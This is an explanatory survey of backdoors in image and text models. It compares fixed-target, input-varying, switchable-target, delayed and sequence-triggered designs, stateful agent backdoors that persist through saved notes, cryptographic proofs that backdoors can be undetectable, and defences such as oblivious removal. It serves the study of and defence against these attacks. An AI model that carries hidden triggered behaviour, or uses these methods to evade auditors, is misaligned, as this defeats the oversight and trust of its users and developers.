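# Sequence-triggered and dynamic backdoors in image and text models, compared with fixed-target backdoors

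## What a backdoor is and what can vary in one

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model produce an output the attacker chose under a condition the attacker knows. The rest of the time, the model behaves like one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing does not reveal the rule. Research on backdoors in deep neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2017, mostly with image classifiers. In the standard design from those years, one fixed pattern in the image produces one fixed wrong answer. Researchers have since built backdoors that require a series of inputs, can lead to several different outputs, or remain inactive for a long time before they take effect. Many tools for finding backdoors are still based on the assumption that one fixed pattern produces one fixed answer.

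### A classifier with a fixed trigger

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's answers mostly match the labels in a collection of labelled examples, called the training data. After that, the weights normally don't change. Nobody writes down the resulting rules in readable form, which is one reason an extra rule can go unnoticed.

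Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that an attacker can easily add such a rule. They used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary image network that sorted them into ten classes with 99.5% accuracy. They put a small bright mark in the same corner of some training images, gave those images wrong labels they chose, and trained the network on the mixture. Planting a backdoor by altering part of the training data is called poisoning. The mark is the trigger, and the output the attacker wants is the target.

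Backdoor attacks are measured by clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the network without a backdoor. On images with the trigger, the backdoored network failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time, so the attack success rate was above 99.9% for every pair. A user who checked the model on a new set of ordinary digits would have had no reason to reject it.

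Digits are an easy case because the corner with the mark is always dark in a clean image. A second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs, taken at varying distances and angles, with triggers about the size of a sticky note. Each of three such triggers caused the backdoored detector to classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. But for the detector trained with one of the triggers, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which might have made a user suspicious if they had checked each class separately.

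A backdoor acts like a second network that detects only the trigger and overrides the first network's output when the trigger is present. In this experiment the attacker could not add a second network, because the user had fixed the architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of the layers. Training on poisoned data instead made the single network perform both tasks. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit model that responded to the trigger, and groups of neurons late in the sign model that became active only when the trigger was present.

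*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples and conventional data poisoning. An adversarial example is a small change that an attacker computes for a particular input to fool a model with no backdoor. Conventional data poisoning lowers a model's accuracy across the board, so the user notices. Even without planting a backdoor, an attacker can sometimes compute a single patch that misleads a model on many or all inputs. Gao and colleagues call this a "ghost" backdoor and say that it usually works less reliably than a planted trigger. It complicates detection because finding a small patch that forces one output doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

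Papers also measure success differently. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences, divide the number of backdoor activations by the number of triggered inputs. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code*, found a paper that counted any wrong answer on an altered input as a success. The two definitions may give similar results when a backdoor has one target, but the results can differ widely when it has several, because producing the wrong target still counts as a success under the second definition.

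### Three meanings of "dynamic"

Papers that depart from the fixed patch often call their backdoors "dynamic", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. If the attacker's patch makes the digit classifier from the earlier example label every digit as a 7, the classifier has a fixed-target backdoor, in which one trigger always produces the same result.

"Dynamic" most often means that the trigger varies. The patch changes its form or position from one image to the next, and the model still outputs 7. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for triggers that vary in both pattern and location, while Abad and colleagues use it only for a trigger that is unique to each input. For video, *Look, Listen, and Attack* (2023) calls an attack dynamic if the trigger differs from frame to frame within a clip. "Input-varying trigger"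 is a clearer name for a trigger that differs between inputs.

Other papers use "dynamic" to describe the target. One patch might turn a 3 into a 7 and another turn the same 3 into a 2, with the attacker choosing between them at the moment of use. Or the patch might stay the same while the true digit determines the output. *BadNets* already included a backdoor of this second kind, in which the mark raised each digit by one, so that a marked 3 was classified as a 4. It worked on more than 99% of marked images, and the average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network without the backdoor. An ordinary classifier can therefore learn several targets without much difficulty. Hussain and colleagues, who study models that process program code, call a target dynamic when it is a slight modification of the model's original output. This definition suits models that output text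 rather than one of ten labels.

The remaining meaning is that the backdoor's behaviour changes over time. The model classifies the same 3 with the same patch correctly today and as a 7 next month. This can happen because somebody changes the model in between. Huang (2020), in *Dynamic backdoor attacks against federated learning*, studied a setting in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A malicious participant switches to a new trigger and a new target at each stage of training. At any one moment the shared model contains an ordinary backdoor, and the change over time comes only from changes to the weights. The weights can also stay fixed while the system keeps track of what it has already processed, as in the delayed backdoors of Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that earlier attacks and defences share an "immediacy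 assumption" that a backdoor acts as soon as its trigger appears.

The overlap in names has led to at least one mistake. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) defines a dynamic attack as one whose pattern changes over time and credits Huang's method to Salem and colleagues, perhaps because their papers' titles begin with the same four words.

For the digit classifier, the designs compare as follows.

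| Design | What the attacker adds | A 3 today | A 5 today | A 3 next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | The same patch each time | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Input-varying trigger | A patch that changes form or place | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Switchable target, attacker's choice | Patch A or patch B | 7 or 2 | 7 or 2 | 7 or 2 |
| Switchable target, set by true class | The same patch each time | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Renewed poisoning during training | One patch today, a new one next month | 7 | 7 | 2 |
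| Delayed activation | The same patch each time | 3 | 5 | 7 |

### Why a plain classifier cannot follow a sequence

The last row of the table is out of reach for the digit classifier as it stands. So is a sequence trigger, meaning one that consists of several inputs or events over time, for instance "answer 7 once a 1 and then a 4 have gone by". The reason lies in how the network computes. Gu and colleagues write it as a chain of layers,

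$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad a_0 = x,$$

where $x$ is the image, $a_i$ is the output of layer $i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are values that training has fixed, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function. The final answer is thus a function $F(x)$ of the current image and nothing else. If a user sends image A and then image B, the answer to B is $F(B)$, exactly as it would have been without A. Reversing the order changes neither answer. Poisoning cannot get round this, because poisoning determines which function $F$ the network computes, and $F$ stays the same from one query to the next.

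A system that responds to history needs a second quantity, its state, which it reads and updates at each step:

$$(y_t, s_{t+1}) = G(x_t, s_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the output at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the state the system carries over from earlier inputs. The same image can produce different outputs depending on $s_t$. Ding and colleagues compare their delayed backdoor with *BadNets* and three later attacks, all four of which they class as instant and stateless.

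A large language model produces many intermediate values as it processes a text, but these are transient, so any information that lasts has to be stored somewhere else. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that systems typically discard the intermediate values once the computation ends. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's computation as stateless in itself, though the model can manage state through its inputs and outputs.

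### Where state can live

A recurrent network works through a series step by step and keeps its memory of earlier steps inside the model, in a set of numbers called the hidden state that it passes from each step to the next. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) describes an agent built on a common recurrent design, the long short-term memory network. A trigger made the agent switch its behaviour completely, and the new behaviour continued after the trigger had gone. Gao and colleagues observe that in a classifier, the effect lasts only while the trigger is present. The recurrent agent's harmful action can also begin several steps after the trigger, so an observer who notices the action is unlikely to connect it with the trigger.

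A video classifier receives all the frames of a clip as one input, so it can respond to a series of frames without keeping any information between queries. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (2023) spreads a single trigger over the frames of one clip, whereas earlier work put the same trigger into each frame independently. Such a backdoor can depend on the order of frames within a clip, but not on the order in which the classifier receives clips.

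Chatbots are similar in that the model receives the conversation so far along with each new message, so the text of the conversation serves as the state. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that a conversation can meet a backdoor's condition just by growing longer, without any special wording from the attacker or the user, although the backdoor did not activate every time.

Language models that carry out tasks with tools, usually called agents, often keep notes. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which every session begins with an empty conversation, but the agent can save notes that the software adds to the prompt of each later session. State can therefore last across sessions for as long as the notes are kept.

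Added program code can give a model a memory of earlier inputs that it would otherwise lack. In *Stealthy and Flexible Trojan in Deep Learning Framework*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) put such code in the software library that runs the model and used a particular sequence of unaltered images as the trigger. They left the model's weights untouched, so inspecting the weights would not reveal the backdoor. By contrast, a tester who has a chatbot's model file can enter any past conversation and see the response, although there are far too many possible conversations to try them all.

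Finally, a backdoored model's output can depend on the other inputs in the same batch. Servers often run several users' requests through a model together to make better use of the hardware. Küchler and colleagues altered a model's structure so that one request could read or change the answer to another. This is a channel between simultaneous inputs rather than a memory of earlier ones, but it breaks the same assumption that the answer to a query depends on that query alone. Küchler and colleagues also found more than 200 models on Hugging Face, a site where people publish models, that accidentally leak information between requests because of dynamic quantization, a way of rounding numbers at run time to save computation.

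### Who can plant a backdoor

Gao and colleagues list six points at which an attacker can insert a backdoor: library code, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative learning, and the deployed system. Most of these involve a supplier of data, models or software.

An attacker who supplies training data can alter the examples and perhaps their labels, but does not control the training procedure or the architecture. Some of these attacks leave every label correct, so a person looking through the data sees nothing odd. An attacker who participates in federated learning can do more, because participants send in changes to the model itself. However, the server may not select the attacker in every round, and it averages the attacker's changes with everyone else's. Huang notes that the shared model can quickly lose the backdoor as a result.

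A model supplier trains a model for a user or publishes a finished one. Gu and colleagues assume that the user specifies the architecture and accepts the model only if it reaches a required accuracy on data the supplier does not have. Within those limits, the supplier may poison the data, change the training settings or set the weights by hand. People who download a finished model usually accept its architecture, and Ding and colleagues and Küchler and colleagues assume the attacker can alter that too. Retraining a downloaded model for a new task may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their American sign model on Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. The backdoor's effect had weakened, though, and it caused a general loss of accuracy without producing a chosen label.

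A software supplier provides the library or hosting service that runs the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker who tampers with a widely used library does not need to see anyone's training data or model architecture and could reach the most victims. The attack by Wang and colleagues, which falls in this category, involved no poisoning or retraining, and the attacker could change the backdoor's behaviour afterwards.

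A plain image classifier doesn't remember earlier queries, so a backdoor that follows a sequence of separate queries requires someone to add memory. A data supplier can't do this, and neither can a model supplier who has to keep to the user's architecture. With a language-model agent, the victim has usually installed memory already. The attacker in *Stateful Agent Backdoors* trains the model on prepared examples and publishes it, and the victim's own software then carries notes from one session to the next.

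## Formal models of targets and memory, and proofs about detection

### Formulas for the target

Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, write the different kinds of target in a common notation. A classifier $f$ gives an input $x$ a label from a set $\mathcal{Y}$, and $y$ is the true label. A trigger function $T$ turns a clean input into a triggered one, for example by adding a patch. On clean inputs the backdoored classifier behaves properly, so $f(x) = y$. With a fixed target, every triggered input gets the same label $\hat{y}$:

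$$f(T(x)) = \hat{y}.$$

When the true class determines the target, a common rule moves each input on to the next label:

$$f(T(x)) = (y + 1) \bmod |\mathcal{Y}|.$$

Here $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels, and "mod" makes the count start again at 0 after the last one. With ten digits, a marked 9 becomes a 0. Researchers call the fixed design "all-to-one" and this one "all-to-all", although an attacker with a picture of a 3 can still only turn it into a 4. For a free choice, the trigger function has to take the wanted label $c$ as a second argument:

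$$f(T(c, x)) = c \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

The attacker can now turn a 3 into any of the nine other digits. The attacker encodes the choice in the image, since $T$ makes a different change for each $c$.

### Backdoors as machines with states

A Mealy machine is a standard model of a system with state. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, a set of possible inputs and a set of possible outputs. At each step it reads an input $\sigma$ while in state $s$. In place of the single rule $G$ from the previous section, it has a transition rule $\delta$ for the next state and an output rule $\lambda$ for the output:

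$$(s, \sigma) \mapsto (\delta(s, \sigma), \lambda(s, \sigma)).$$

A coin-operated turnstile is a simple example.

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Push | The bar holds | Locked |
| Locked | Coin | The lock clicks open | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | Push | One person passes | Locked |
| Unlocked | Coin | The coin drops back out | Unlocked |

A push has different results in the two states, so order matters. A coin followed by a push lets somebody through, but the reverse order doesn't. The state is only a summary of the past. It records whether somebody has paid, but not how many people have gone through that day.

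Dai and colleagues use this formula to describe their backdoored agents. The state records how far the attack has progressed, and the input is what the agent observes in the current session. One of their machines waits until three conditions have all occurred, in any order, so three yes-or-no entries are enough to record its progress. The formula describes ideal behaviour, which the trained models followed in most but not all runs.

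A fixed-target backdoor is a Mealy machine with a single state $s_0$:

$$\delta(s_0, x) = s_0, \qquad \lambda(s_0, x) = f(x).$$

The next state is always the same, so it has no effect. The other two target formulas also need only one state. The number of targets and the amount of memory are therefore separate properties, and a backdoor with one target may need many states. To act on the thirtieth input after the trigger, a machine needs 31 states, one for the time before the trigger and one for each count from 1 to 30. Five bits are enough to store the current state.

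### How memory multiplies the number of tests

A tester with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the system. Suppose the tester has 1,000 probe inputs and wants to try every ordered sequence of a given length, with repeats allowed.

| Length of sequence | Sequences to try | Queries | Time at 100 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
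| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 3 | 1,000,000,000 | 3,000,000,000 | 347 days |

This growth matters only if the system retains information from one query to the next. A plain classifier does not, so testing the billion triples would reveal nothing beyond the 1,000 single tests.

It also matters less if the tester can look inside. A tester who can set the machine's state directly needs one test for each combination of state and input, which is 2,000 tests for a machine with two states and 31,000 for the delayed machine above. If inspection shows that the system cannot store anything between queries, the tester can ignore sequences. Inspection helps less with a chatbot, because every possible conversation is a different state.

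Even for a backdoor without memory, the 1,000 single tests help only if one of them contains the trigger. There are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, so black-box testing can easily miss such a backdoor too. Cryptographers have proved that it will miss some backdoors.

### Proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a user who pays somebody else to train a model. A malicious trainer returns a backdoored model $\tilde{h}$ in place of the honest model $h$ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the model gives a different output. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ gives practically the same verdicts on both models:

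$$\left| \Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] \right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, which sets the size of the secret keys. The right-hand side is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. For black-box undetectability, $A$ may only send queries. For white-box undetectability, $A$ receives the architecture, the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because an auditor who has the weights can also run every black-box test.

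The black-box theorem applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and they are enough to build digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. The backdoored model contains the original classifier and a signature checker, and a valid signature in the input activates the backdoor. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Seeing the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help, because a signature for one input is not valid for another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability. The attacker can obtain any output for any input, so the theorem covers targets chosen at the time of use.

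However, the checker remains in the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that white-box inspection would easily find it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implemented the idea for image classifiers, with the checker as a separate block next to the network. Inspecting the model's structure would reveal that block, but black-box queries would not.

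The white-box theorems of 2022 cover far fewer models. One concerns random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right)\right).$$

The trainer draws the values $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and keeps them fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$. The label is the sign of the weighted sum of cosines. A dishonest trainer can run exactly this algorithm on exactly the data the user specified and tamper only with the random numbers. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the label. Since there are only two labels, this is the rule $(y+1) \bmod |\mathcal{Y}|$ with $|\mathcal{Y}| = 2$.

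To distinguish the doctored random numbers from ordinary ones, an auditor would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar theorem covers random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in which a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. It assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard, meaning roughly that no efficient method can find a weak pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data. The evidence for this assumption comes from the planted clique problem, the task of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

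In practice, anyone who sees an input with and without the Fourier-feature backdoor's trigger can subtract one version from the other to obtain the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which is that an outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the trainer's. The theorem is still correct, but a backdoor that gives its owner no advantage over anyone else is a limited threat. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies a different limitation: the proof needs a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. The weights of a pretrained network don't follow any distribution that can be written down in this way.

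### Obfuscated networks, language models and deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the supplier obfuscates the network before release. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program so that, if two programs have the same size and behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them was rewritten. The theorem assumes that such obfuscators and one-way functions exist.

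The backdoored network contains a lock that opens only for a secret seed. The lock stores the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a longer string that looks random. If the stored string were truly random, almost certainly no seed would produce it, so the lock could never open. The network would then behave exactly like the honest one, and the obfuscator would hide the difference between them. No efficient test can distinguish the truly random string from the pseudorandom one, so the network whose lock does open is equally well hidden. A digital signature also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

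Kalavasis and colleagues explain why building the lock from a hard logic puzzle instead would fail. The proof needs puzzles that are hard on average, whereas computer scientists conjecture that no efficient algorithm solves *every* satisfiability puzzle.

For language models, the target is a whole behaviour, with a second, malicious model replacing the honest one when the lock opens. This version also assumes a method for hiding messages in ordinary text, which the paper does not construct, and it leaves open whether the backdoor is non-replicable. In both versions the honest supplier must also obfuscate its model, so the theorem does not apply to a user who expects an ordinary set of weights. Bogdanov and colleagues add that general-purpose obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use.

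A backdoor can also be detectable but infeasible to trigger without the key. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes an earlier construction of this kind for transformers. It builds cryptographic functions into the weights, so it lacks full white-box undetectability, and an inspector who noticed the unusual weights might reject the model. But no efficient adversary can find an input that activates the backdoor, so trigger inversion, which searches for a small input change that forces a given output, would fail.

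The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues does not rely on obfuscation and covers deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into a smaller number $m$. The later layers must not turn small changes into very large ones, or the reverse. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are. Then even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor. The statistical difference between them is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it shrinks as the first layer compresses more.

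This is possible because every honest network of this type already contains pairs of very different inputs with almost identical outputs. The trainer arranges to know a vector $z$ such that $x$ and $x + z$ form such a pair for every input $x$. If standard lattice problems are hard, an outsider cannot efficiently find pairs whose outputs are nearly as close, and the trainer's advantage grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$. An attacker could use these pairs to make one input pass for another, but the theorem does not guarantee that the attacker can choose the label. The backdoor therefore gives the attacker less control than the attacker's-choice formula does, but it is much better hidden.

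### Removing or blocking a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that retraining a model a little can fail completely to remove a backdoor that the user can't detect. Anybody can rewrite a network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't change it at all. They also analysed a defence that averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. It works if the noise is clearly larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and too much noise ruins the model's accuracy.

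Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found cases in which backdoor removal provably works. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo some $n$ but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. Suppose the user wants $7 + 5$ modulo 100 and suspects that the program is wrong on this pair. The user picks a random number, such as 38, and uses the program to compute $7 + 38 = 45$, then $5 - 38$, which is 67 modulo 100, and finally $45 + 67$, which is 12. The program never receives the original pair. Each round uses three calls, so it goes wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error very small.

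The trick depends on the structure of addition, and the theorems for machine learning also require structure in the true labels. If the labels are close to what the paper calls a Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree or a function of only a few input variables, a defender can produce an entire clean model. If the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can compute a clean answer for one input at a time. The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights or make uncheckable assumptions about the model in either case. The paper also shows that no such method can work for every data distribution. Nobody has shown that the labels in image recognition or the outputs of a language model have the required structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

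A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and refuse triggered inputs as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The attacker chooses a data distribution and a clean function $f$ from a known family. The trigger, a single input $x^*$, is then drawn at random. The attacker replaces $f$ with another member of the family, $f^*$, which has a different output on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

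A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the family's VC dimension. The VC dimension, a measure of the family's flexibility, is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. To win, the defender predicts the function's output on the suspicious input from its outputs on other inputs, repeats this with fresh samples, and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output.

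A defender with limited computing power can defend every family of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that such a defence is impossible for the family of all polynomial-size circuits, again assuming obfuscation. The positive results assume that the trigger is random, so the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker chooses it, as a real attacker may well do and as the designers of a patch do.

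### Whether the findings of 2026 affect the assumptions

All of these impossibility proofs depend on some mathematical problem being hard, and in late 2026 AI systems found weaknesses in some well-known cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) discusses a new quantum algorithm from Anthropic that attacks certain problems on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The Fourier-feature theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, without that extra structure, so these findings do not undermine its assumption.

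On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. If one of the affected algorithms is a signature scheme, backdoors built with it may no longer be safe from forgery. The black-box theorem would still hold, because it requires only that some one-way function exists, and an attacker could switch to another scheme. It is less clear whether the obfuscation results would hold, since the known candidates for obfuscation depend on further assumptions and the announcement gives too little detail to check them.

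### What the theorems leave open about ordinary poisoning

The cryptographic backdoors require a trainer who can tamper with the random numbers or build a hidden checker into the model. An attacker who only contributes poisoned training data can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues write that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable" to an auditor with white-box access. They cite spectral defences, which look for the statistical traces that poisoned examples leave in a model's internal values.

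There is also a weaker impossibility theorem for poisoning. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that no detector can work against every possible poisoning attack on every possible kind of data, unless the number of possible examples is very small. This holds even if the detector can examine the training data and is given the exact distribution of clean data. For images the size of MNIST digits, their bound implies that such a detector would need a training set of very roughly $10^{944}$ images, whereas MNIST has 60,000.

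In this theorem, each detector has some attack that defeats it, but a different detector might catch that attack. The cryptographic theorems are stronger because in them a single backdoor defeats every efficient detector. The bound also disappears if poisoned examples never resemble anything that could occur in clean data, as may be true of a conspicuous patch on a mislabelled image. Pichler and colleagues state that detection can still work in specific scenarios. They conclude that a detector has to make some assumption about the attacker.

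In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about training data. Without some knowledge of how the data are structured, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. A small hat that appears in many training pictures of one class might be an attacker's mark or just a common accessory. They assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and derived a detection method with a guarantee, which also worked well in practice. The guarantee does not cover triggers weaker than some natural feature.

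*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj, 2021) proves that poisoning cannot plant a backdoor in several natural learning settings, and constructs successful attacks for others. Under certain assumptions, adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, can reveal that a training set contains a backdoor.

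## Experiments with triggers that vary and targets that can be switched

The models in these experiments handle each query separately, so every trigger has to fit inside a single input. Most of the experiments use small images, usually from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles), GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) or Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes).

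### Triggers that vary from image to image

Salem and colleagues built three designs. In the simplest, each trigger is a small square of random pixel values, placed at one of several positions. In the second, a small neural network generates the pattern inside the square. In the third, that network also takes the attacker's chosen label as input, so the pattern depends on the label. They tested the designs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that they sorted into eight classes by combining three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is smiling.

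With a single target, the attack success rate was 100% on all three datasets. On MNIST (99%) and CelebA (70%), clean accuracy matched that of a model without a backdoor, and on CIFAR-10 it was less than two percentage points lower. When Salem and colleagues then made every label a possible target, the success rate was still about 100%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.0%, 92.1% and 92.0% for the three designs, compared with 92.4% without a backdoor.

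When there are several targets, the first two designs give each label its own region of the image, so the position of the square determines the output, whatever its pattern. Only the third design uses the pattern to select the label, which lets triggers for different labels share a position.

The triggers also varied less than the word "dynamic" suggests. The main experiments used four positions. The third design worked as well with 8 or 16 positions as with four, but the success rate and clean accuracy both dropped significantly when the square could appear anywhere. On MNIST, the generating network produced nearly identical patterns until Salem and colleagues added more randomness to it.

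In Salem and colleagues' basic scenario, the attacker controls training. However, poisoning the training data is enough for the random squares, and also for the other two designs if the attacker prepares the triggers beforehand. When the researchers poisoned MNIST using triggers from generators trained on CIFAR-10, the triggers still worked on 100% of images.

In all three designs, a square that works on one image also works on others. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, wanted triggers that work only on the image for which the attacker made them. Let $g(x)$ be the trigger generated for image $x$, let $B(x, t)$ be the image $x$ with trigger $t$ added, and let $c$ be the target. For an image $x$ with true label $y$ and any other image $x'$, their two requirements are

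$$f(B(x, g(x))) = c, \qquad f(B(x, g(x'))) = y.$$

The attack success rate measures the first requirement. To measure the second, Nguyen and Tran gave each test image a trigger made for another image and measured how often the model classified it correctly. With a fixed target, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of MNIST images, 99.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.8% of GTSRB images. With another image's trigger, the model classified 95.3%, 88.2% and 96.8% correctly, in the same order. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.7%, so a mismatched trigger still caused some errors there.

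Each trigger worked only on its own image because Nguyen and Tran included examples of mismatched triggers in training. When they trained a CIFAR-10 model without these examples, its accuracy on images with another image's trigger fell to about 10%. A model that always predicted the target class would get the same score, since a tenth of the images belong to that class. The triggers were therefore interchangeable, even though they looked different from one another.

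The attacker in this design controls the whole training process and has to keep the generator for later use. Salem and colleagues point out that their square can be printed and stuck on an object, whereas Nguyen and Tran's patterns are scattered across the image.

### Triggers that move, in sound, text and images

Salem and colleagues trained their models on triggers in every position they later used. In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) asked whether a trigger trained in one position could also work in others. Global average pooling is a common layer that replaces the values a network has computed for different places in the input with their average. This discards much of the information about where something was, so a trigger learned in one place might work in another.

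The experiments used pairs of similar networks, one with the layer and one without, and each experiment was repeated ten times. The attacker could poison a small part of the training data but had no control over the architecture. Each trigger appeared in one position during training and in three positions during testing. In most cases the backdoor reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

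In a large network that recognised spoken commands, the trigger worked in all three positions with the pooling layer, but only in the position used in training without it. In a small network for the same task with 30 commands, the pooling layer stopped the backdoor from working even in the position used in training.

The text experiments used film reviews, which a model classified as positive or negative, with a fixed phrase as the trigger. One network responded to the phrase wherever it appeared, with or without average pooling, because another of its layers already picks out the most important phrases in a text. In the other two networks, the phrase's position hardly mattered with average pooling, but the attack success rate did not exceed 65% unless the researchers let the model overfit, memorising details of its training examples.

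The clearest negative result was on CIFAR-10 images, where the success rate reached 90% or more only if the trigger's position was the same in training and testing. In three of the other combinations of positions, the global average pooling layer raised the success rate, but only to 33%. Koffas and colleagues conclude that an attacker can rarely get a position-independent backdoor this way. The network has to be large enough to learn the trigger from a few poisoned examples, but must not generalise so well that it ignores those examples.

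A text trigger can be a phrase, a writing style or a type of sentence structure. With the last two, the words differ from one text to the next and only the form stays the same.

### Targets set by the true class

Nguyen and Tran repeated their experiments with the all-to-all rule, in which each class's target is the next class. The triggers varied as before, so the comparison isolates the effect of the target.

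| Dataset | Clean accuracy, fixed target | Attack success, fixed target | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | Attack success, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 99.3% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| GTSRB | 99.3% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 98.1% |

In the all-to-all experiments, the success rate was about one percentage point below clean accuracy on every dataset. A plausible explanation is that with a fixed target, the model only has to detect the trigger, so the attack can succeed even on images the model would otherwise misclassify. Under the all-to-all rule, the model has to classify a cat correctly before it can output the label that follows "cat", so its ordinary errors also make the attack fail.

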